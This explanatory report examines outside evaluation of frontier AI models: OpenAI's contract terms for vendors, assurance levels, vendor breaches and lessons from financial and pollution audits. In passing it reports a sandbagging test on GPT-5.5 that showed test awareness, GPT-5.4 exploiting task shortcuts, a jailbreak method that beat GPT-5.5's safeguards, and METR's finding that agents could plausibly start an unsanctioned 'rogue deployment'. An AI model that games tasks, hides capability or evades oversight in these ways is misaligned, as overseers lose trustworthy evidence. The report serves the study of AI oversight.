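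Another clause lets the vendor use its work for noncommercial research, teaching and academic publication, provided it reveals no confidential information without advance written permission. OpenAI must also approve any publication in writing. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as printed does not limit it to those grounds or set a deadline for its answer. A developer acting in good faith would approve a critical report under these terms, but a less scrupulous one could block it by not replying.

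A "Non-Public Model" is any version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the vendor's proposed publication date. Outputs from such a model are confidential, and so is any work the vendor produced by using it. This restriction ends for the finished product when it launches. But OpenAI may never release the early snapshots and helpful-only versions that are most useful for finding dangers, so results from them can stay confidential long after the product is on sale. A vendor with deeper access may therefore be able to publish a smaller share of its findings.

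The terms in another excerpt are less restrictive. They end the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and let researchers publish non-commercial findings about publicly available versions without OpenAI's approval. This excerpt uses "Researcher" and "Receiving Party" where the others use "Supplier", so it probably comes from a different type of agreement, and a vendor may not get both terms. Few people may still be using the model after two years.

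The vendor may disclose information when a law or court order requires it, but it must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The printed excerpts contain no exception for a vendor that wants to warn a regulator on its own initiative.

OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors with money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It states that "no payment is ever contingent on the results". This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but the vendor still has an interest in being hired again.

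### Access and testing time

By default, OpenAI gives assessors models it intends to release and provides deeper access when it considers this necessary. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary". Developers have good reason to be careful, since a leaked model or training method could be worth billions or help an attacker. But the developer usually decides what is necessary, and it may not know in advance what a good evaluator would want to see.

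The most important thing for an evaluator to get is often access to the model without its safeguards. If a model with safeguards fails to explain how to culture a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. Only testing a version without safeguards can show which is true, while testing the version with safeguards shows what a customer could get out of the product. OpenAI gave both versions to the evaluators who tested GPT-5's biological and hacking abilities.

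Reasoning traces, the text a model writes to itself while working on a problem, can change how evaluators interpret a test score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo told the model that high scores might lead its makers to remove the skill or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly in two versions of the test. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was in an alignment test, while none of the comparison samples did. If Apollo had seen only the answers, it would have had much less reason to doubt that the model would behave as well outside a test.

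An evaluation's result also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry after a failure. It depends, too, on the budget of tokens, the small units of text that models process. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget for a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators describe such a score as performance at a given budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. It also asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test in Codex, its own coding agent. This is sensible because a clumsy harness makes a model look weaker than it is, but it also means that the client is advising on how to test its own product.

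Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. The British institute found a single attack method that got GPT-5.5 to produce prohibited hacking content for every malicious request it tried, but OpenAI had supplied those requests. The result was bad for OpenAI, so it had evidently not chosen an easy set. If the safeguards had held, though, readers would have had to ask whether other requests would have got through.

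In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks to test a model and often had only days. Evaluators lose some of that time to low limits on how many questions they can send, or to faults that appear only after hours of testing. A developer may update the model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results. Haste can also work against the developer by making a model look more capable than it is. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but when people checked the successful runs, they found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks. Counting only genuine successes reduced the estimate to about six hours.

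Evaluators also need protection from the developer, because their questions usually run on the developer's computers, and a developer that sees them could train its next model to answer them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without adequate privacy for evaluators, outsiders can't fully trust the evaluators' independence or results. OpenAI offered some GPT-5 testers an arrangement in which it kept none of their data, but Brundage and colleagues found that companies often declined to promise not to train on test material.

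A vendor has the most bargaining power over access before it starts work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on the vendor's rights in advance, so that the developer cannot restrict them when the vendor starts to follow up on a worrying result.

### From the draft report to the client's decision

Reviewing the draft lets the client correct mistakes and protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues support giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors, provided they cannot unduly influence the conclusions. In practice, correcting errors and influencing conclusions are hard to separate. Suppose a vendor writes that it bypassed a safeguard "easily", and the client objects that an expert needed six hours. The six hours are a fact that belongs in the report, but whether that counts as easy depends on which attackers the safeguard is supposed to stop.

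METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published reports on OpenAI's models after this kind of review. But a published report does not show what the client asked the vendor to change, and outsiders may never hear of a report the client did not approve.

OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to publish the claim they were testing, the nature of the tasks, the exact system they tested, the budget, the methods they used to draw out its best performance, and their checks for distorted results. With these details, a reader could judge a test far better than from the usual paragraph in a system card. The playbook leaves open how to evaluate whether a model is inclined to misbehave, which is a large part of Apollo's work. Its list also omits who paid, which requests for access the developer refused, and what the developer removed from the draft. Evaluators may withhold even the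 listed details for security or confidentiality.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency and, where feasible, disclose enough for others to repeat their work. By contrast, the contract terms OpenAI published make the work confidential unless an exception applies.

Other developers have disclosed different terms, or hardly any. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessors without naming them, and Brundage and colleagues found it typically unclear whether such assessors may discuss their work. METR's terms for its embedded work at Anthropic give Anthropic no veto over publication and let METR disclose redactions. These terms are considerably better for the public than the publication terms OpenAI released a year earlier. However, they are known mainly from what METR and Anthropic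 have chosen to report, whereas OpenAI published some of the actual wording.

The client decides what happens to the findings, but some developers have committed to passing them on. Under Anthropic's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework had to share any external feedback with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust after deciding to release a model but before releasing it. The board and trust could then object, though the executives had already made their decision. The framework did not require anyone outside the company to replicate its tests.

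### How OpenAI's terms compare with AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum issued its standard, AEF-1, about two weeks after OpenAI published its excerpts. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) lists Conrad Stosz of Transluce, Charles Foster of METR and George Balston of AVERI among the standard's authors, so evaluators wrote it themselves. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Union, endorsed the standard's key provisions. The Forum's open letter of September 2026 set further conditions for evaluators working inside a developer.

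Brundage and colleagues, citing AEF-1, recommend that access agreements clearly state the auditor's rights and obligations and how it may use what it sees. OpenAI's contract excerpts detail the vendor's obligations and how it may use its work, but they do not give it a right to see anything. Other parts of the contracts may do so.

AEF-1's independence rules include a check of evaluators' employment and a requirement that they disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. The September letter is stricter in some respects, ruling out ownership or governance by frontier developers, other significant business with them, and any payment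 that depends on the findings. OpenAI's policy meets the payment condition, but its excerpts do not mention the others. Neither AEF-1 nor OpenAI's terms address an evaluator's fear of losing future access, which Bak-Coleman also considers a gap in AEF-1.

The sharpest conflicts are over disclosure and publication. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to disclose their methods, their findings, the nature of their access and the broader terms of the work, but OpenAI's excerpts make the terms of the agreement confidential. The Forum also wants evaluators to keep "full editorial control". A vendor that needs its client's written approval to publish lacks that control, even if the client rarely refuses.

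OpenAI has not broken a rule here, because the Forum cannot bind developers. The Forum's letter also concerns embedded work, while the excerpts come from contracts for testing before release. The situation is more awkward for the Forum's members, such as METR, which has published work on OpenAI's models that OpenAI reviewed first. Evaluators could give their standard more force by refusing contracts that don't meet it, but they might then lose access to the models.

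### Levels of assurance

A vendor that had ten days with a chat interface and one that had six months inside the company can both call their reports independent assessments. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. A higher level means that the auditor has more reason to be confident in its conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could have strong evidence that the safeguards are poor.

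| Level | Typical engagement | What the auditor can see | What it may still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, on one system | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; reasoning traces; some private documents | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least, on one or more systems and wider company practice | Some of the model's inner workings; full safety arguments; sample logs; staff in several departments | Problems in areas it did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
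| AAL-3, high | Several years, on the whole company | Complete access to all models; continuous monitoring; any relevant process or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, by several independent teams | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

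Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1, the lowest level, the peak of current practice, so much of what developers described as third-party testing in January 2026 fell short of it. They counted METR's review of the sabotage report among the first audits to reach that level. As far as they knew, the most access any private evaluator had received was testing through the developer's interface, a limited number of private documents, reasoning traces, helpful-only models, one staff interview and the company's own assurances on certain points. An auditor with that much access can notice a glaring fault or a dangerous skill that ordinary tests bring out, but has to take most of what the company says on trust and learns little about systems outside the engagement. Brundage and colleagues admitted that some professions would not call this an audit.

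They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has since had more access than AAL-1 requires. But AAL-2 also requires months of work, including reproducing some of the company's tests and comparing its written policies with what staff do, and the team started only in October. The levels are also a better measure of an auditor's opportunity to find problems than of its skill, and a weak auditor with complete access could still miss what a good one would find in three weeks.

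### The same model under a narrow and a broad scope

Suppose a developer hires a capable vendor to find out whether its new model can break into a company's network without human help. The figures below are invented, but the conditions resemble those in real engagements.

Under a narrow scope, the vendor gets ten days with the version that customers will use, with its safeguards on. The harness is simple and the budget is small. The vendor makes 60 attempts, all of which fail. It accurately reports that in ten days of testing it found no evidence that the system could complete such an attack.

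Sixty failed attempts do not show that the model cannot do the task, even if every attempt was a fair test. If the true success rate were 1%, the vendor would still have about a 55% chance of seeing 60 failures in a row (0.99^60), and an attacker who could try 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At the usual 95% confidence level, 60 failures rule out only success rates above about 5%. These figures apply only to attempts like the vendor's. They do not show how the model would do with a better harness or ten times the budget, or whether it failed because of its safeguards.

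Under a broad scope, the same vendor spends four months on the same model. It receives a helpful-only version, a strong harness, a large budget and the reasoning traces, and it may interview staff. The model succeeds in 15 of 60 attempts without safeguards, and a specially built attack gets past the safeguards in 3 of 60. An engineer mentions in an interview that the company's staff use a version that has no safeguards and has wide access to the company's internal network.

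Both reports are true, but they support different conclusions. The narrow one lets a reader infer that the public product resists a modest effort to misuse it. The broad one shows that the model has the skill, that the safeguards stop most attacks but not all of them, and that no customer will ever see the riskiest version. Brundage and colleagues call the mistake of judging a whole company by its best-behaved product "portfolio blindness". Even the broad report does not cover models that nobody mentioned to the vendor, and it could be out of date within weeks if the developer gives the product a new tool or relaxes a filter.

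The developer also looks worse after the broad review, although its model is the same and it now knows what to fix. If customers and regulators compare only the headline findings, a developer that commissions a thorough review will seem more dangerous than a competitor that paid for ten days of testing through a chat window. Publishing the scope beside the findings would correct much of this distortion, but under contract terms like those OpenAI has made public, the vendor may need the client's permission to publish it.

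## What specialist vendors add and what the company loses

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company also gave METR the models' raw reasoning and private details of how it used and monitored AI. METR added its own tests and concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust. None of the four companies could have reached a conclusion about the whole group, because the others would not have shown it their unreleased models.

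### Where a vendor's expertise comes from

A vendor with several clients can build a test once and use it many times. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with a developer. A developer that wrote the same tasks could score its own models but would have no early results from its rivals to compare them with. A vendor can also apply skills gained with one client to its work for another. A METR employee was one of two outside testers who reported gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. METR had done similar work at Anthropic that spring.

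Some vendors know things that AI companies have little reason to know. OpenAI wrote its long-form questions on biological weapons with Gryphon Scientific, which had experience with dangerous pathogens in national security work. SecureBio supplied another 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The Frontier Model Forum argues that developers who buy such knowledge when they need it don't have to keep large permanent teams for every possible risk. This saves money, but the developer may have nobody on staff who can tell whether the biology is right.

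Government bodies could develop more of these tests themselves. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues accept that much of the necessary expertise and data is in the private sector, but point out that any organisation with the money and time can build up knowledge of a field. Part of a vendor's advantage is therefore that it started earlier. Thurnherr and colleagues also think people overestimate the need for security clearances, since many useful biology tests measure only whether a model can help with ordinary laboratory problems.

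Outsiders may also question a test that insiders have stopped questioning. This benefit is harder to demonstrate than the benefit of rare knowledge, but the methodology review of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss provides some evidence of it.

### The review of gpt-oss

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise its method for retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, to help with biological and cyber attacks. The reviewers received a draft paper, unpublished details of the training data and tests, and an hour of questions with the researchers. According to METR (2025), recommendations had to be achievable within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the model.

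OpenAI and METR each published a count of the results.

| | OpenAI's count, all reviewers | METR's count, its own advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 22 | 17 |
| Adopted | 11 | 8 |
| Marked as urgent | 12 | 6 |
| Urgent and adopted | 9 | 5, and 1 in part |

The counts are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five, yet they would have to account for six of the urgent ones. METR also notes that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 as adopted, while METR's own table adds up to eight. The two organisations probably grouped or labelled some items differently. The discrepancy is small, but a reader with only OpenAI's figures would not have noticed it.

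The most useful advice concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on the other three of four biology tests, so ProtocolQA could strongly influence whether OpenAI classed a model as highly dangerous. METR asked for further checks on the test. OpenAI replaced an earlier version of it that had overstated performance and re-ran every model. It also trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors and added a new troubleshooting test that the models could not have seen in training.

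OpenAI published its reasons for declining three urgent recommendations. The first was to let the model attempt every test several times and keep the best answer. OpenAI had partly tried this and expected it to add little. The second was to drop ProtocolQA from the danger criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI declined because no other test gave the same warning. The third was to run a comparison with its closed models' refusals, which OpenAI declined because those models rarely refused the harmless stand-in questions. OpenAI also declined eight of the ten less urgent recommendations. METR says that OpenAI explained its decisions to METR, but the public explanation covers only the three urgent recommendations.

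The reviewers improved how capability was measured, but METR had less success when it asked what would count as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI first described a holistic judgement. It later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not tell METR what they were.

It is hard to say how much the review helped. OpenAI concluded that even the retrained model fell short of High capability, and it published no evidence that the advice changed the decision to release. Its own staff might also have found the fault in ProtocolQA eventually. But the changes are specific and METR confirmed most of them, which is much better evidence than a general statement that experts gave feedback. OpenAI also published the improved method, so other developers can copy it.

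### Specialists in financial auditing

Accounting researchers have studied for decades whether auditors who specialise in an industry do better work. In *Does Big 6 Auditor Industry Expertise Constrain Earnings Management?* (2003), Gopal Krishnan compared clients of the six largest audit firms. He classed a firm as a specialist in an industry based partly on its share of that industry's audits. He then estimated discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' estimates and that managers can use to make results look better. These were larger at companies with non-specialist auditors by an average of 1.2% of total assets, or $12 million for a company with $1 billion in assets.

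The difference in audit quality may have had little to do with the auditors. Companies choose their auditors, and large, stable companies tend to choose differently from small, risky ones. In *Does Auditor Industry Specialization Improve Audit Quality?*, Miguel Minutti-Meza (2013) matched specialists' clients with similar companies that had other auditors and found no difference on the usual measures of quality. He also found no difference among companies that switched auditors. He concluded that an auditor's market share is an unreliable sign of industry knowledge, not that such knowledge is useless.

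In an experiment that tested knowledge more directly, Vincent Owhoso, William Messier and John Lynch gave banking and healthcare auditors cases with planted errors (*Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review*, 2002). The auditors found errors more effectively when they worked in their own industry.

A vendor that sells several services to one client might also learn something from one job that helps with another. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, compared the fees paid to auditors from 1995 to 2000 by American companies that had to correct their published accounts and by similar companies that did not. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work were less likely to have corrected their accounts, as one would expect if auditors learned something useful from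 tax work. But the researchers found no such benefit when auditors designed financial computer systems, and companies that paid more for unspecified services were more likely to have made corrections. These are correlations, and more careful companies may simply buy more tax advice.

This research gives AI developers reason not to judge an evaluator by its client list. METR's 12 partnered reports show that it has experience, but not how much it misses. A developer could adapt the planted-error experiment to test a prospective vendor before relying on its verdict. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a similar test from 2025, in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed had less access than the others.

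### Lessons that stay with one client

A vendor may be unable to share what it learns from one developer with the next. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model may see its outputs, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" even among colleagues who know which model it is. METR shares its tasks, methods and software more widely among its staff and eventually publishes much of this work. It can therefore reuse its tools across engagements fairly easily, but a discovery about one company's model may not reach the METR researcher testing a competitor's.

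METR has good reasons for these rules, since a developer would be very unlikely to give it a secret model without them. But they remove part of what a vendor with many clients could offer. In its study of the four developers, METR reached a conclusion about the industry but tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, which left the public with little help in telling which was the most careful. It also accepted some redactions that it might have contested, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. METR disclosed these choices and said that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

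In a smaller example from the gpt-oss review, METR's account originally mentioned differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, as part of its complaint about the unclear danger criteria. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and had METR remove the reference. METR says its conclusions stayed the same, but other evaluators lost a detail about how OpenAI had responded to criticism.

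A more serious case would arise if a tester found a dangerous weakness at one developer but a confidentiality clause stopped it from warning another developer with the same weakness. Outsiders would rarely learn of such a case, because the clause would also keep the weakness secret.

### Losing the ability to judge the work

A client needs some of a vendor's skill to judge the vendor's work. Thurnherr and colleagues observe that interpreting a test can require detailed knowledge of how it was built. A company that stops building tests will gradually have fewer people with that knowledge. It may then accept a poor report or reject a good one because it can't tell them apart.

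This has happened in other fields. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 found that, through years of job cuts and outsourcing, NASA had lost experienced staff with the hands-on knowledge to oversee safety. NASA still had contractors who knew the shuttle well, but it was less able to question them. Because NASA was also cutting jobs, the case cannot show how much of the damage came from outsourcing.

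There is no comparable investigation of an AI developer. Outsiders would struggle to detect the problem, because companies do not normally publish how many of their own staff could repeat or dispute a vendor's test. In the technical parts of AI evaluation, developers usually have more expertise than vendors. Few outsiders could have repeated OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, for example. Developers are more likely to become dependent on vendors in biology, since a developer can have hundreds of excellent programmers and very few virologists.

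The same release shows why a client should keep its own staff even when it hires a good vendor. SecureBio found that a retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available at the time, which could have been a reason not to release it. Then two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out. OpenAI's staff tested them and found that they were about as capable as the retrained model on these tests. SecureBio's comparison had quickly gone out of date, and OpenAI could update it without waiting for another engagement. However, OpenAI had an interest in the answer, and a client can use the skill it needs to correct a vendor to explain away an unwelcome result.

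### Many developers and few testers

All 12 of METR's partnered evaluation reports cover models from OpenAI or Anthropic. METR has also worked with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. SecureBio has tested models for OpenAI, and Anthropic lists it among its evaluators. A few organisations therefore supply much of the private outside evidence about the most capable American models.

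If these testers tend to miss a danger, their clients may miss it too. Suppose a tester misses a certain danger one time in five. If two developers hire different testers whose errors are unrelated, both developers will miss the danger one time in 25. If they hire the same tester and it makes the same mistake for both, they will both miss it one time in five. The second clean result would seem to confirm the first, but it would add almost no evidence. The reliance on a few testers is well documented, but any harm from it is not, and a shared mistake would be hard to spot.

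ProtocolQA shows how a shared error could spread. Its earlier version overstated the performance of all the models OpenAI ran on it, which would have misled anyone who compared their scores with the human baseline. The error made the models look more dangerous than they were. An error in the opposite direction would be worse, and developers would have less reason to investigate it.

An important advantage of using one tester is that scores from the same tasks are easier to compare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the lack of technical standards makes results from different assessors hard to compare. An industry with many testers would need common methods to get the same benefit, and a second tester to repeat the most important results.

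Developers that rely on a shared vendor are also exposed to its other business decisions. In 2025, some of Scale AI's clients had to reconsider their data-labelling contracts after Meta bought a large stake in the company.

### Breaches at vendors

METR, which holds secrets from several competing developers, had two security incidents in the spring of 2026. In March, someone stole a digital key that gave METR access to public AI models (METR, 2026). A researcher had put the key on a personal server whose login protection silently failed. The thief used it for three weeks and spent about $600,000 in free credits from a developer. METR was slow to notice partly because its own evaluations regularly use enormous amounts of computing, and partly because nobody could set a spending limit on the key.

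The May incident could have been much worse, because METR had accidentally left open a route to a database of unpublished evaluation data while attackers were searching its public systems for weaknesses. The attackers seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. The database should have held only material from public models, but it also contained some sensitive model data. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers did not find it, and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. It calls both incidents near-misses. While investigating the May attack, METR also shut off its staff's access to sensitive data, so an attack on one vendor can interrupt work for several developers.

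Attackers reached client credentials at Braintrust, which sells software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that hackers got into one of its cloud accounts in May 2026, and that Braintrust urged customers to replace keys that might have been stolen. A breach at Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, directly affected the largest developers. It came through LiteLLM, an open-source program that attackers had tampered with. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Hackers said they had taken more than four terabytes of data, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* noted that Mercor had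 not confirmed this or the full extent of the exposure.

Information from the Mercor breach then reportedly helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because it is good at finding security flaws. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, writes that the users met in a private online chat and got in on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group combined that person's access with details from the Mercor breach to guess where the model was. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the contractor evaluated Anthropic's models, and that Anthropic had found no sign of the activity spreading beyond the vendor. The users reportedly did not attempt any cyberattacks.

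This is the clearest case of safety work creating a safety problem, because a restriction on a dangerous model failed through a company hired to test Anthropic's models. The failure required weaknesses at two vendors, so a review of either one alone might have missed it. But doing everything in-house would not have made Anthropic safe. The model's existence had first become public through a database that Anthropic had left open, and employees at the 40 companies also had access to the model. Each vendor is one more place where information can leak, and a developer has to weigh that risk against what the vendor is likely to find.

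### When knowledge does spread

Vendors spread knowledge more widely when they can publish without the client's approval. METR secured this right for its report on the four developers, whereas OpenAI had to approve METR's earlier reports on GPT-5 and gpt-oss. The new terms still let a company withdraw silently before it approved any disclosure, which could have hidden the most troubling result. A better contract would let the vendor disclose a withdrawal. It could also let the vendor warn other developers about a type of weakness once the client has had time to fix it, which is roughly how security researchers have long handled software flaws. The warning need not identify the client.

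Shared tests also help, but a published test can lose its value when its questions end up in a model's training data. SecureBio kept its virology questions private while letting OpenAI run them. Several developers can use a test this way and get comparable results, as long as someone other than the vendor checks the questions for mistakes. OpenAI had experts review the questions in its new troubleshooting test, then gave the test to 12 PhD scientists to measure human performance. A second evaluator could take both steps for a vendor's private test without publishing it.

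None of this helps a developer whose staff cannot challenge the vendor's work. For each serious risk, the developer needs people who can repeat part of the test, recognise a bad recommendation and explain in writing why they rejected it. OpenAI had such people when a reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA. Without them, it might have dropped the only biology test on which o3 still scored below the experts.

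## What happens to audits when the client pays

A vendor with expertise the developer lacks can still write a report that suits the developer. AI evaluation is too new for anyone to know how often this happens. But companies have long paid the pollution auditors, credit raters, factory inspectors and accountants who judge them, and researchers have compared many of their reports with better evidence.

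### When a soft report pays

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that would embarrass its client. It can describe the fault plainly, or it can soften the report by calling the fault minor or leaving it out. As a matter of money alone, softening pays when

(fall in the chance of renewal after a harsh report × value of future fees) > (chance of exposure × loss if exposed)

An auditor's financial incentive depends on whether it expects to lose more by being harsh or by being soft. Suppose the client would renew the contract nine times in ten after a soft report but only six times in ten after a harsh one, a fall of 30 percentage points. If the future work is worth $8 million, a harsh report costs the auditor an expected $2.4 million. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of someone exposing a soft report, which would cost the auditor $20 million in lawsuits and lost clients. The expected cost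 of a soft report is then only $1 million, so the auditor does better by writing one.

If the chance of exposure rises to 15%, softening the report costs an expected $3 million and the honest report becomes the better choice. The break-even point is 12%. If the chance stays at 5%, the loss from exposure would have to exceed $48 million to make the honest report the better choice. These figures are invented, and many auditors would report the fault regardless of the expected costs. But the formula helps explain why similar payment arrangements can produce very different audits.

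*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Some auditors also charge little for a first audit in the hope of selling more later, which makes future fees matter more. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 66% of revenue and 70% of profits from services other than auditing, so a firm that lost an audit client could lose far more than the audit fee.

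The pressure to keep a client can also be stronger for a partner than for the firm. A firm with thousands of clients can withstand losing one, but a partner's career may depend on a single large account. Some economists have argued that big firms should resist client pressure better because they have more to lose, though Moore and colleagues found the research on this inconclusive.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes a similar argument about bond rating agencies. Critics say that payment by the rated company distorts ratings to the extent that the agencies face no real threat of a damaged reputation or a regulator's penalty.

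### How auditors come to share the client's view

The formula assumes that the auditor knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. Moore and colleagues argue that most compromised professionals never decide to mislead anyone, but become compromised gradually, in a process they call "moral seduction".

An auditor can slide into covering up a client's violations over several years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second, the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was doubtful. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will correct it before the next audit. By the fourth, the two are working together to hide what they did. At each step, honesty would certainly hurt the auditor right away, while staying quiet only risks disgrace later.

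Several habits of mind make it easier for auditors to gradually come to favour the client. People with a stake in a conclusion look harder at the evidence against it than at the evidence for it. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors approve or reject accounts that the client has drafted. People who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known opinions tend to move towards those opinions, and an auditor's client is such an audience.

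In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether people with divided loyalties believe what they say. Participants' judgments shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even in private judgments where they had a clear incentive to be objective, which suggests that they had persuaded themselves.

If this is how auditors go wrong, the threat of punishment will deter them less than the formula implies, because people who believe their own report see no risk in signing it. Investigators may also find no evidence. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) looked for an email or memo proving that consulting work had corrupted an audit. The accounting industry answered that nobody had shown a single tainted case. Moore and colleagues reply that an auditor with no corrupt intent would leave no such memo. That is a fair point,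 but an unbiased auditor would leave no memo either, so their theory is hard to test in any particular case. They also concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers the quality of audits.

### The Gujarat experiment

Stronger evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court introduced a scheme that required plants likely to pollute heavily to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the state pollution board. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work.

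Many auditors charged too little to have taken every measurement they reported. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites plants and auditors who said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that disclosed what they paid gave an average of 24,000 rupees, or roughly $480. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

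With the pollution board's cooperation, the researchers took all 473 plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, that fell under this part of the scheme. They randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for the audits of 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
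- A central pool of money paid the auditor instead of the plant.
- The fee was a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to measure a random fifth of the auditors' readings again. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

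Late in the experiment, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit for airborne dust and soot, and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, they found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

The colleges found readings scattered widely on both sides of the limit, not clustered just under it as the auditors had reported. Honest readings could cluster there if factories cleaned their smoke only as much as the law requires, but then the colleges would have found the same cluster. Auditors even reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, probably because inventing a figure just under the limit costs less than measuring a very low one. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported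 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. It did not end them, as the figures for dust and soot show.

| Share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, 9 in 2009 and 15 in 2010. These firms reported a reading as legal 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms. The difference also suggests that much of the false reporting was deliberate, since a firm that reports truthfully at one factory and invents figures at another in the same season almost certainly knows it is doing so. Ordinary cheating is therefore a better explanation for the Gujarat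 results than moral seduction, though moral seduction may explain a good deal about accountants.

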